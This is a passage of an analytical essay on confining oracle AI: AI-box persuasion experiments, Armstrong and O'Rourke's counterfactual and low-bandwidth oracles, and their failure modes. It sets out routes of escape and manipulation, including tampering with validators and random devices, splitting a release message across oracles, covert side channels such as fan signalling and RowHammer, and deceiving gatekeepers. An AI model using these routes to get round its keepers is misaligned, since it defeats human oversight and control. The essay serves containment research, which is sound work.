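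The advantage seems to come from the amount the AI can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and produced them almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Keepers could therefore make a boxed AI less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its replies. But these limits only brought the AI down to the level of a very good human persuader, and humans played the AI in every role-play that the AI side won.

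The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, hence the headline figure of more than three times as much. The exact ratio is less certain than the AI's lead, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

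A donor resembles a gatekeeper in one important way, which is that both have to act, not merely change an opinion, because of what someone types. They otherwise have little in common. The donors had not resolved or been instructed to refuse, had no reason to see giving a few pence to a children's charity as a mistake, and did not know that they might be dealing with an adversary. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that results may differ when the stakes are higher. The averages also reveal little about the most stubborn people, and a sensible laboratory would pick its gatekeepers from among them.

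Persuasion also fades. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would help little if a gatekeeper could open the box on the spot, since a release may be impossible to undo. It strengthens the case for a waiting period, but the experiments do not show how much of the effect would wear off in a week or a month.

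*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with permission to lie could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Participants mostly could not spot the lies, which suggests that a gatekeeper might not be able to rely on doing so. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up. People the model had misled even rated it as more informative than did people it had talked out of a theory. A later correction reversed the damage, but a gatekeeper would have to receive it before releasing the AI.

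*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that AI was more persuasive than people who were paid for succeeding, including when the aim was to deceive. Experience may help a little, because over repeated interactions people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. But an oracle that answered honestly for years and lied only when it mattered would give its keeper no such warning.

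No controlled study seems to have put a language model in the AI's role against human gatekeepers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) comes nearest, with a war game in which language models play both the AI that tries to escape and the guard, but it cautions that playing at escape differs significantly from escaping. An experiment with people would not be hard to design. Researchers could pay volunteers well to keep an AI boxed, assign some to work alone and others in pairs, and publish the transcripts.

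### Should a boxed AI hold conversations at all?

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy cited Yudkowsky's wins, described Corwin and Tuxedage as having replicated them, and inferred that people should not let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence. Past a higher level, they thought developers should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. They did not specify either level.

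"Replicated" overstates the evidence, which is a set of unpublished chats, one of them under altered rules. But the recommendation does not depend on a reliable success rate. The games support the narrow claim that some gatekeepers give in some of the time, and that is enough if a single release could be catastrophic. The newer experiments make the recommendation more pressing, since AI systems already in use can out-argue champion debaters in a short text chat.

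Tuxedage's advice to other players gives another reason to single out conversation. Tuxedage says that no trigger works on everybody, so the AI's player has to discover what will move this particular gatekeeper, and should control the pace so that the gatekeeper has no time to think. Both require an exchange, so an AI that prints one answer and then stops can do neither, although it may still have learned a good deal about its reader from the question.

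Restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would go further. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes this as an effective way to stop an AI from persuading people to release it, but the restriction is severe and has the drawbacks that put developers off. Developers who won't accept those drawbacks can limit what a persuaded person can do, as the later BoMAI design was meant to do by shutting the operator in with the machine, or they can try to give the AI no reason to persuade anyone.

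## What does the counterfactual oracle assume about its box?

In a paper revised in 2018, Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to give the oracle no reason to persuade anyone, rather than make gatekeepers harder to persuade. Their escape model assumes that the oracle always has an output *e* that gets it released, so they changed what the oracle gains by choosing *e*. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, which cannot persuade anyone.

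Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's ability to persuade people, but they also assume that it has no side channels out of the box. They write "even assuming the boxing is perfect", and they rely on this assumption in two quite different ways.

In the paper's explanation of why oracles are dangerous, the assumption of a secure box is a concession to people who trust boxes. If real boxes leak, the case for worrying about oracles only gets stronger, so readers can accept that case without believing in perfect boxes.

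Once they propose their own designs and call them "both safe and useful", that claim depends on the box being secure, because an oracle that can affect the world through the electricity meter may have something to gain whether or not anyone reads the printout.

The abstract makes the narrower claim that the oracles will not manipulate their users into releasing them. The conclusion is less careful, because it leaves a secure box out of its conditions for safe use and lists only that the tasks remain episodic and that the keepers take certain precautions with multiple oracles. A reader who skipped to the end could easily think the designs are safe in a leaky box.

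### Paying only for unread answers

If the water company rebuilt its forecaster as a counterfactual oracle, a quarter would go like this:

1. The engineer types in her question. The machine produces a forecast, which goes into a sealed memory and not to the printer.
2. A random device decides whether this will be an erasure event. The chance might be one in a hundred.
3. If there is no erasure, the company fixes the reward at zero and shuts the machine down. Only then does the printer release the forecast to the engineer.
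4. If there is an erasure, the printer stays blank. Ninety days later the validator, an automated program, compares the hidden forecast with the real water level and sets the reward.

The machine does not know in advance which of the two will happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *o* is the oracle's output, *F* is the quantity it has to predict, and *S* is a score for how well the two match. The factor *I*_E equals 1 if the erasure event *E* happens and 0 otherwise, so it reduces the score of every answer that people read to zero.

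The score should be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of a water shortage, where a shortage counts as 1 and no shortage as 0. If the penalty is the square of the error, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 1 has 0.30, so the forecaster does best by being honest. If the penalty is just the size of the error, the average penalty is 0.42 for the honest forecast and still 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

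With the squared error as the penalty and *p* as the probability of erasure, the average reward for an answer *o* is

𝔼(*R*) = −*p* · [Var(*F* | *E*) + (𝔼(*F* | *E*) − *o*)²]

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, or long-run average. Var(*F* | *E*) is the variance of *F* when nobody reads the answer, a measure of how widely the water level scatters around its average. The oracle cannot change the variance, so it gets the highest reward by making the other term zero. It does this by answering *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the average water level in a world where the printer stayed blank. The probability *p* multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect which answer is best unless it is zero.

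The output *e* is now a poor choice. If an erasure happens, nobody reads *e*, and the validator scores it as a forecast, presumably a very bad one. If no erasure happens, the engineer may well let the machine out, but the company has already fixed the reward at zero. A forecast of a water shortage that sends every household to fill its bathtub is a poor choice for the same reason, because it helps cause the shortage only when people read it, and the reward is then zero.

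If the company asks four questions a year and erases one forecast in a hundred, it would score one forecast every 25 years on average, which is far too few to learn from. It could train the machine on old records before relying on it, or erase more often and go without the forecast in those quarters. The company is also limited to questions whose answers an automated program can check later.

### Twenty-six companies

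Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a simulation in which an oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. People who read a prediction react to it in ways that change the profit.

Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the oracle's forecast. If people do read it, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times the forecast. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, because it is rewarded only when its forecast stays hidden. People then read the forecast, and the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

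An oracle rewarded for accuracy on forecasts that people do read would look for a number that comes true once they have read it. That number is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle need not understand this to reach it. If it repeated the last profit as its next forecast, its forecasts would rise from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and 9.53, and continue to approach 10.5.

The self-confirming forecast is exactly right, and the counterfactual one is off by 1.8. The advantage of the counterfactual design is therefore that readers know what the number means, not that the forecast is more accurate for them. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, explains that a counterfactual prediction describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it, whereas knowing what value a self-confirming prediction will take requires understanding the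 structure of the world very well. In this example, if readers reacted with a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the self-confirming profit would jump from 10.5 to 42, while the counterfactual forecast would still be 6.

Armstrong also suggests using the gap between the two predictions to estimate how manipulative a forecast could be. Here the gap is 4.5, which is most of the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast. A gap that large would be a good reason not to publish the self-confirming figure.

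The simulation supports the part of the design that deals with self-confirming predictions. It provides no evidence about confinement, because the simulated oracle can only output profit predictions and has no box to escape from.

### What has to be true of the box

Armstrong's post dispenses with the reward. Its oracle simply predicts the next observation in a series, on the assumption that an erasure is about to happen. This version is useful here because it includes the box in the mathematics. In the notation of the reward formula, it requires that for any two answers *o* and *o′*,

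P(*F* | *E*, *o*) = P(*F* | *E*, *o′*)

Once an answer has been erased, the probability of each outcome must not depend on what the answer was. Armstrong says this holds if the setup is well designed and "there is no information leakage". The 2017 design needs the same condition, because its best answer is 𝔼(*F* | *E*) only if the oracle cannot influence *F* after an erasure.

The equation still does not cover every leak. A machine could send a message through the meter while it was working, then print the same forecast that it would have printed anyway. Its choice of answer would have no effect on the outcome, so the equation would hold, but the box would have leaked. Altogether the design relies on at least six premises about confinement:

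- There is no side channel.
- Shutdown is reliable. When the engineer is going to read the answer, the episode has to end before she does, and nothing of the machine may keep running elsewhere. A machine with a side channel could copy itself out first, so this premise partly depends on the one before it.
- An erased answer stays hidden. Nobody finds it in a log file or a backup, or on the screen of a curious technician.
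- The oracle can neither predict nor influence the random device. If it could tell which answers people would read, it would know when a bad forecast costs it nothing.
- The oracle cannot manipulate the validator, including during the ninety days in which the validator waits for the real water level.
- Nobody puts the same question to a second oracle, or asks the same oracle again after an erasure.

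Breaking the last premise can undo almost everything the design achieves. Suppose two investment firms each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the profit of the company in the example, and each firm independently erases one answer in a hundred. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second oracle's answer 99 times out of a hundred, and they react to it just as strongly. Each oracle therefore has to predict a profit that depends on the other's forecast. The only forecast that is best for both is about 10.4, almost as high as the self-confirming 10.5, even though each oracle is rewarded only when its own answer is hidden.

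The firms could fix this by sharing one random device, so that both answers disappear together. Both oracles would then predict 6. But the firms would have to know about each other, and competing investors have good reason to keep their oracles secret.

### What would a leak be worth?

Armstrong and O'Rourke do not calculate how much the oracle would gain by tampering if a leak in the box let it reach the validator through a side channel. The calculation here is derived from their reward formula.

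With squared-error scoring, an honest oracle gives the best possible forecast and earns −*p* · Var(*F* | *E*) on average. An oracle that makes the validator record a perfect match every time earns 0. Tampering is therefore worth at most

*p* · Var(*F* | *E*)

The same limit applies if the oracle leaves the validator alone and changes the world to fit its forecast, for instance by taking over the sluices to bring the reservoir to the predicted level. It also applies if the tampering only sometimes works, in which case the oracle gains less.

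If the forecasts are typically off by 5 percentage points, the variance is about 25. With one erasure in a hundred, the oracle can gain at most 0.25 points by tampering, compared with 25 if the company scored every forecast. It can gain more on harder questions, because the honest forecast misses by more, and nothing on a question whose answer it can predict exactly.

A gain of 0.25 is small, but an oracle that maximises reward will take any gain that has no downside, and it may accept some loss to get one. If plotting to reach the validator made the forecast slightly worse, that loss would matter only after an erasure, so *p* would shrink the loss and the gain by the same factor. Cutting the chance of erasure from one in a hundred to one in a million would therefore not change which is larger.

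A penalty that applies whether or not there is an erasure does make a small *p* useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes such a penalty for AI agents in general, with sensors like those in a burglar alarm around the parts that need protection. If the penalty for setting off an alarm is 200 times the most that tampering could gain, even a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected loses more than it gains on average. For the water company the penalty would be 50 points, so with a one-in-a-hundred risk of detection the oracle would lose half a point on average, twice what it could gain. The sensors would have to work, and the oracle would have to know that they do.

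The same paper recommends capping the reward. Without a cap, an agent that earns a point for every paperclip a sensor counts could gain so much by making the sensor report a huge number that tampering would be attractive even with a 1% chance of success. Squared-error scoring already has a cap, because an exact forecast gets the best possible score.

But changing the scoring can make tampering far more attractive, even if the best answer stays the same. To avoid negative scores, the company might award 100 points minus the squared error. An honest forecast would then earn about 75 points after an erasure and nothing otherwise, so the oracle would have a strong reason to interfere with the random device. If it could force an erasure every time and also fake a perfect score, it would gain 99.25 points, about 400 times as much as before.

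### Can a simple validator escape the problem?

Critics objected in 2019 that the counterfactual oracle had moved the problem of containment rather than solved it. The engineer no longer has to resist the oracle's arguments while a reward is at stake, but the company now needs a validator and a box that are secure against a superintelligence. The design also forbids anyone from looking at the hidden answer to see whether something has gone wrong.

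Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, thought that the validator could be too simple to manipulate. He described the oracle in terms of supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples that come with the correct answers, called labels. An erasure means that the keepers have chosen the current question as a training example. They lock the oracle's output away, obtain the label without any influence from that output, and then use the validator to measure the distance between the two. The validator only subtracts one number from another, which takes no judgement, so the oracle can't persuade it and would find very little in it to hack.

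The random choice also addresses a familiar problem in supervised learning, that a system may do well in training and badly afterwards because the questions have changed. Wei Dai quotes Christiano's argument that any question may become a training example, and that the keepers decide this only after the oracle has answered. As long as the oracle cannot predict the choice, it cannot behave well in training and differently in use, so the guarantee depends on the random device as well as the validator.

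In the comments, Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, replied that making the grading system very hard to hack "runs into the same problems as boxing". The validator is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. A chip has to do the subtraction, however simple it is, and a sensor has to measure the water level.

Wei Dai asked whether the precautions at least made the risk much smaller. Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual method of training a system by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its error, would not push the system towards hacking the grader. He saw the danger as a problem of inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to pursue the goal its training was meant to instil.

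Wei Dai followed this up by distinguishing two kinds of oracle. One tries to reduce the real distance between its forecast and the label, and the other tries to reduce the number the validator computes. They behave identically in every training episode in which neither hacks anything, so the keepers cannot tell from the scores which one they have. Only the second would attack the validator if it got the chance.

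Wei Dai first thought that an oracle of the safer type would answer Turner's objection completely. Then he noticed that it could also reduce the real distance by changing the label, which for the water company means getting at the sluices. The oracle might never break out of its box, but it would still be looking for a way. The keepers need an oracle that reduces its error while acting as if it had no influence over the label, even if it does have some. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent", wondered whether anyone could train one, and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind.

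Turner's objection is correct, because a design whose safety depends on an untouchable validator still needs a box around the validator. But the design still helps, because a program that does a subtraction is much easier to protect than an engineer who reads whatever the machine prints, and its builders can inspect every line of it.

This defence restricts the answers. Subtraction works for a water level, but the printout in the basement also includes a paragraph of reasons, and no simple formula measures how far a paragraph is from the truth. If the validator ignores the reasons, the oracle can write anything there without penalty. If a cleverer program grades them, the company has a more complicated validator to defend. The simplest solution is to print only the number, which brings the design closer to the low-bandwidth oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in the same paper.

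Wei Dai also listed dangers that remain even if the oracle never touches the validator. One is that a hostile government or another AI might seize the validator before the label arrives. An oracle that predicted this could earn its reward by giving the answer the future owner would want, even if that answer harmed the people asking. The danger grows with the length of the forecast, because the box has to protect the validator from outsiders until the label arrives. Other oracles face this danger too, but it was one of his reasons for calling the claim that the two designs are safe and useful "wrong or misleading".

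### Erasing the answer only in the plan

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes Koen Holtman's variant, an oracle whose only action is to display a text on a screen. It learns a model of the world, then makes an altered copy, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which text would best predict what happens in the planning world and displays that text in the real one. This design does not use a validator that waits for the real outcome.

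For the company in the simulation, this oracle would also answer 6. The keepers always get an answer, and the oracle has no score in the basement to tamper with because it computes the quality of each candidate inside its own model. Nobody in the planning world sees the text it chooses, so the text changes nothing there and the oracle cannot do better by choosing a persuasive one.

The model is hard to learn because the oracle has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but the real screen is never blank, so its records contain no examples. The random erasures of the 2017 design would provide some, and Holtman interprets them as a form of exploration, in which a system takes an unusual action to find out what happens. He also suggests that a more sophisticated learner could use occasions when people asked about something else. For example, if the water company asked only about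 corroded pipes for a quarter, the learner could use that quarter's records to learn how households behave without a reservoir forecast.

The variant still relies on the premise about other oracles. Holtman warns that the answers become harder to interpret and use if people in the planning world routinely turn to a second oracle when the first one's screen is blank.

The design still needs a physical box. The planning world describes what the oracle's answers are for, but the computer that does the planning still draws current and gives off heat. If the learned model is wrong, the oracle's reasoning about the blank screen may be wrong too. Holtman claims only that the design "intends to deliver answers which are less manipulative" than those of an oracle that plans with the real screen.

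## How much does a low-bandwidth answer channel fix?

The low-bandwidth oracle, the second design in the 2017 paper, receives its reward for answers that people read, so its operators protect themselves by restricting it to a short list of possible answers or to answers of a set length. A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, because it receives no reward for the ones people read.

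Bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass through a channel. Choosing one answer from a list of *n* conveys log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among 32 answers conveys five bits. A 500-character explanation, at eight bits per character, would take 4,000 bits.

### Earlier proposals

The idea of limiting an oracle's answers dates back to at least 2012, when Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* described a range of possible oracles, from systems that can answer any question to systems that answer only yes, no or unknown on a single topic.

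Yampolskiy built his confinement protocol of the same year around what he called safe questions, whose answers people could find without the AI. A group of experts could review each question before anyone asks it. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer that look equally promising, and each would take three years to develop and test. The AI says only which to try first.

If exactly one of the two cures works, a scientist who picks at random needs either three or six years to find it, or four and a half on average. An honest oracle saves a year and a half on average, and an oracle that always lies adds a year and a half. The keepers therefore know before they ask how much harm the worst possible lie could do, but only because both cures are harmless to test and the keepers could have done all the work themselves. Few of the questions people would want a superintelligence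 to answer meet those conditions.

The Oxford group also recommended limiting an oracle's output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that an oracle restricted to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need considerably longer to manipulate anyone into releasing it. Letting it report a probability to three significant figures would increase the risk, though its keepers might then need to ask fewer follow-up questions. Three significant figures convey about 10 bits and a three-way answer about 1.6, so six or seven three-way answers can convey as much information as one probability.

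The strictest version, in *The AGI Containment Problem*, allows the AI only a handful of multiple-choice answers. The paper calls this information-theoretic containment and credits it to Yampolskiy. A few bits of output are supposed to leave the AI no room to hide messages or tricks. The Oxford group made the weaker claim that manipulation would take longer. The two claims are compatible because the stronger one also assumes a limit on the number of questions. Without that limit, restricting each answer slows the oracle down but doesn't cap the total information it can send.

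### A list or a length

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's escape model, *e* is the output that gets the oracle released. The low-bandwidth oracle would gain from printing *e*, so its keepers have to make sure that it can't.

Designers can limit an oracle's answers in two ways. They can write a list *L* of allowable answers and check that none of them would lead to an escape. Or, to allow freer answers, they can estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow only messages shorter than that.

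A short list of permitted answers is much easier to check than a length limit. Anyone can read 32 answers and consider what each would lead people to do. An arbitrarily intelligent oracle can choose among them more cleverly than its keepers expect, but it can't give an answer that isn't on the list. A length limit that allows every message shorter than *K* bits permits 2ᴷ − 1 messages, counting the empty one. If *K* is 20, that is about a million messages, and someone who read one a second without stopping would finish in 12 days. If *K* is 50, it would take 36 million years, so the keepers have to rely on a general argument that no message so short could be dangerous.

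Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating *K*, and experiments can prove only that a limit is too high, not that it is low enough. If skilled persuaders hired by a researcher can get a gatekeeper to open a box with a 300-character message, *K* is at most 300 characters. If their 100-character messages all fail, a better persuader might still succeed at that length. The persuasion experiments of 2026 already suggest that a few sentences are too many, since the human debaters changed people's opinions with short replies.

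*K* also depends on the question. If the engineer asks "Should I open the sluices?", she has written nearly all of the dangerous message herself, and the oracle needs only one bit to complete it. The same bit would be harmless if she had asked whether a pipe is made of iron. The keepers therefore can't work out one safe length and apply it to every question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it "highly unlikely" that a yes or no answer to a single question would lead to the oracle's release. They define the allowable answers as those that people know or strongly suspect to be safe, and they accept that keepers who are unsure of *K* may have to use a much smaller list than they would like.

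### When safe answers combine

Keepers whose list is too small may be tempted to use two oracles. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. One oracle could supply the first 5 bits and another the last 5. But the keepers have checked only the 32 answers on *L*, not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations in *L* × *L* that the two oracles can produce together.

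The water company could make this mistake with two dams on the same river. It asks one oracle to choose how much water to release from the upper dam and another to choose for the lower dam, each from a list of 32 settings. The engineers have confirmed that every setting is safe while the other dam is shut, but neither list covers combinations of settings, and fully opening both dams floods the town.

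Two oracles can also deliberately split a message that leads to their release. Each prints half, and both then collect far more reward than honest answers would have earned. They may not need to communicate, because two copies of the same program that face the same situation could work out the same message and each print its own half.

Armstrong and O'Rourke would prevent this by finishing with the first oracle before starting the second. The keepers verify the first oracle's answer, give the oracle its reward and terminate it, so it can't gain from whatever the second one prints. This requires people to be able to check the first half of the answer on its own, which they can't do with half of a safe's combination. But to find one leaking pipe among 1,024, they can ask the first oracle which of 32 districts is losing water, confirm its answer with flow meters, and then ask the second which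 of that district's 32 pipes to dig up.

A single oracle can combine answers in the same way if it maximizes its total reward over many questions. Suppose a dangerous message takes 20 bits, each answer carries 5, and the reward for each answer is between 0 and 1. An honest answer typically earns 0.9, while a fragment of the message earns 0.2 because it answers the question poorly. Over 100 questions, honest answers earn 90. If the oracle instead uses its first four answers to send the message, gets control of its reward and collects the maximum for the other 96, it earns 96.8.

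An episodic oracle would compare only 0.9 with 0.2 on the current question, so it would have no reason to print the first fragment. This works only if the episodes really are separate. Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest* adds that the oracle must face no further questions before the episode ends.

Shortening the list of possible answers makes each one easier to check in advance, but it weakens a safeguard that the Oxford group proposed. The keepers ask several oracles the same question and prevent them from communicating, so that a lie succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. With 32 possible answers, 31 are wrong, and two lying oracles that pick among those independently and at random agree about 3% of the time. If the only answers are yes and no, just one is wrong, so any two lying oracles agree automatically.

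### What can people ask?

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the stock market to show how a list and a reward together define a question. *L* is a list of companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. When the week is over, it receives

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

Here |*L*| is the number of companies. The paper does not define *r*(*o*), but the formula makes sense if *r*(*o*) is the rank of the named company, with 1 for the best. On a list of 32, naming the top company earns 1, naming the second earns 30/31 or about 0.97, and naming the last earns 0.

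Maximizing this reward is slightly different from answering the question as worded. Suppose one company has a 40% chance of finishing first and a 60% chance of finishing last, and another is certain to finish fifth. Naming the first company earns an average reward of 0.4. Naming the second earns 27/31, or about 0.87, so the oracle names the second, which is certain not to finish first. If the keepers want the company most likely to finish first, they should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for any other.

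Ranking works for shares because everyone can see how all 32 performed, but it doesn't work for choosing a research project to fund, because nobody learns how the unfunded projects would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one.

*Contest* has a simpler version for a million possible projects on AI safety. The oracle names team A, the keepers draw team B at random, and the oracle earns its reward if they judge after a year that A did better. This is closely related to the stock-market formula. A project with rank *r* beats |*L*| − *r* of the |*L*| − 1 others, so its chance of beating a random one is exactly *R*(*o*). The keepers can therefore give the oracle the same incentive as a full ranking by funding only two projects. (A list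 of a million projects conveys about 20 bits, however, and nobody will have examined every project on it.)

The keepers' assessment can be entirely subjective, and a sufficiently intelligent oracle might not even need an explanation of what they want. Armstrong and O'Rourke think this lets the keepers pursue goals of the kind "We'll know it when we see it". But it also rewards the oracle for recommending whatever the keepers will approve of in a year, so a project that is good at impressing them would do as well as a good project. It would help if the assessors didn't know which project the oracle had chosen.

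A contest entry by sandfort, a LessWrong user, combines the two 2017 designs to get longer answers. Each oracle chooses from a short list but is scored only after an erasure, so the keepers almost never have to score an answer. The keepers run many such oracles in sequence and stop at the first erasure. With a 1% chance of erasure, 20 oracles with 5 bits each would deliver all 100 bits about 82% of the time. The entry says the combined design is no safer. Since 100 bits may well exceed *K*, its safety would depend on the counterfactual reward and hardly at all on the short lists.

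### Harmless to read, harmful to follow

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they score it, so its predictions can be self-confirming. The safest questions are those whose answers don't depend on anyone knowing them, such as whether a pipe has a hole in it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions where the answer does have an effect, as long as it doesn't change which answer is best. They call these questions top answer preserving. The list must include a blank answer, ∅, and the condition is

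argmax 𝔼(*R*(*o′*) | *o* = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(*R*(*o′*))

where argmax picks out the answer *o′* on the list with the highest expected reward. On the left, people see only a blank. On the right, they see the oracle's answer. If the two sides match, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

Suppose there are two companies, Alder and Birch. If people see a blank, Alder's shares rise 5% and Birch's rise 3%. Suppose also that naming a company adds one percentage point to its rise. If the oracle names Alder, Alder's shares rise 6% and Birch's rise 3%. If it names Birch, Alder's shares rise 5% and Birch's rise 4%. Alder is the best answer either way, so the condition holds.

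If naming a company adds four points, Birch wins 7 to 5 when the oracle names Birch, and Alder wins 9 to 3 when it names Alder. Either answer now earns the full reward, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the company that would have won without being named. In a less predictable market, it would favour the company whose shares react most to a recommendation, which might be a small one that few people trade. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it.

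The condition is hard to check in advance because it compares what happens after an answer with what would have happened after a blank. The keepers could occasionally print a blank to find out, which is roughly what erasure events do. They could also show the answers to fewer people. *The AGI Containment Problem* considers publishing an AI's output a much bigger risk than showing it to developers, and this is clearly right for answers about share prices.

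The oracle might also choose an answer for effects that have nothing to do with the question. *Contest* acknowledges that low-bandwidth answers are self-confirming, but argues that having few possible answers limits the potential for manipulation. A comment below it describes a remaining risk. Suppose a dangerous AI is about to arise, and one of the listed courses of action would stop it. If that AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle will recommend a different one.

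It isn't obvious why an AI that had already won would bother to pay, but the example doesn't need such an AI. A research team on the list might be willing to bribe the assessors, and an oracle that could predict this would have a reason to recommend that team. Every answer on the list is harmless to read, but following one could still do damage. To limit this kind of damage, the keepers would have to be willing to follow even the worst recommendation on the list, as Yampolskiy's scientist could with either cure.

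### Could yes-or-no answers cause a catastrophe?

According to an argument from an online forum, even an oracle that can only say yes or no could be catastrophic if people ask it enough questions. The oracle answers correctly for a while to gain their trust while it works out the plan that best serves its own goal. Any plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros, which people can recover by asking whether the first bit is a one, then the second, and so on. The oracle can therefore put the plan into its answers and eventually lead people to carry it out.

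The counting is right. Two hundred yes/no answers allow 2²⁰⁰ different transcripts, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, but they carry only as much information as 25 characters of text at eight bits a character. The number of questions has no natural limit, though, and a company that asks enough of them will eventually receive as many bits as a long letter contains.

The rest of the argument is much weaker. A series of answers is a plan only if someone reads it as one, and people choose the questions. If the engineer asks 200 times whether a particular pipe is leaking, the answers could spell out a sentence in binary, but she will use them to decide where to dig. The argument also works only if the oracle gives up reward now for a later goal, which an episodic oracle would not do.

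Checking the answers leaves the oracle even less freedom. If its keepers check every answer and accept no errors, only one of the 2²⁰⁰ possible transcripts will pass, the one in which every answer is correct. If they tolerate up to five errors in 200 answers, the oracle can choose which answers to get wrong, and about 2.6 billion transcripts will pass. That gives it about 31 bits to use as it likes, compared with 200 if the keepers check nothing.

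The argument is more convincing if the person asking the questions wants to do harm. Someone could tell the oracle to think of a program for taking over the world, and then ask for it one bit at a time. A program of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions, or less than six days at one a minute. Even a one-bit limit on each answer would not prevent this, so the keepers would have to limit the number of questions or control who asks them.

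Honest keepers could reach a bad outcome too, if the answers steer what they ask next. Twenty yes/no answers can single out one of about a million designs for a new dam, and the oracle influences the choice at every step. Writing all the questions in advance would reduce this influence but make the oracle much less useful, because people often don't know what to ask second until they have heard the first answer.

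### The limit applies only to answers

Limiting the answer channel does not limit side channels. Suppose the water company allows its machine one 5-bit answer every ninety days. If the machine could signal with its fan at the 900 bits an hour that Guri's team achieved, it could send about 1.9 million bits in the same period. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists other examples. A program can access memory in a pattern that creates radio interference, which a reprogrammed phone can pick up. In an attack called RowHammer, a program repeatedly reads two rows of a memory chip until bits change in the row between them, even if the program has no permission to alter that row.

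RowHammer is a particular worry because software has to enforce the list, and an oracle that could alter that software's memory could alter the list. The keepers' best defence is probably to run the check on a separate, very simple machine that receives a number from 1 to 32 and prints its own copy of the answer with that number.

Even the permitted 5-bit answer can carry extra information through its timing. If the oracle can choose the minute within an hour at which it answers, it has 32 × 60 = 1,920 distinguishable outputs, or about 11 bits. The company can remove the extra bits by always printing the answer at noon, but someone must first notice that the printing time can carry information.

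### Limits on stealing a model

AI companies have started to limit bandwidth for a different purpose, to prevent theft of their models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, including preliminary "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone who stole the weights could run the model on their own computers, without the company's monitoring or safeguards.

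Anthropic's controls limit how fast data can leave its internal systems, and model weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out. Unusual traffic during that time gives security systems a chance to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its systems. The company also says that setting up the controls forced it to find out how data was leaving those systems. It may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

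The limit on an oracle's answers has to stop persuasive messages, which are much smaller than a model's weights. At about 32 kilobytes a second, stealing a hypothetical model with one terabyte of weights would take a year, while sending a persuasive message of 1,000 characters would take a thirtieth of a second. The message would also look like ordinary traffic, because the model is meant to answer people in text.

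Anthropic's protections were also designed against different adversaries, all of them human, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. Anthropic excluded nation-state attackers and more sophisticated insiders from the scope of these protections. The same controls would hinder an AI that tried to copy itself to another computer, because it would have to move its own weights, but they would not stop it from persuading someone to act on its behalf while it stayed where it was.

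## How did the sealed-room design of 2019 treat its box?

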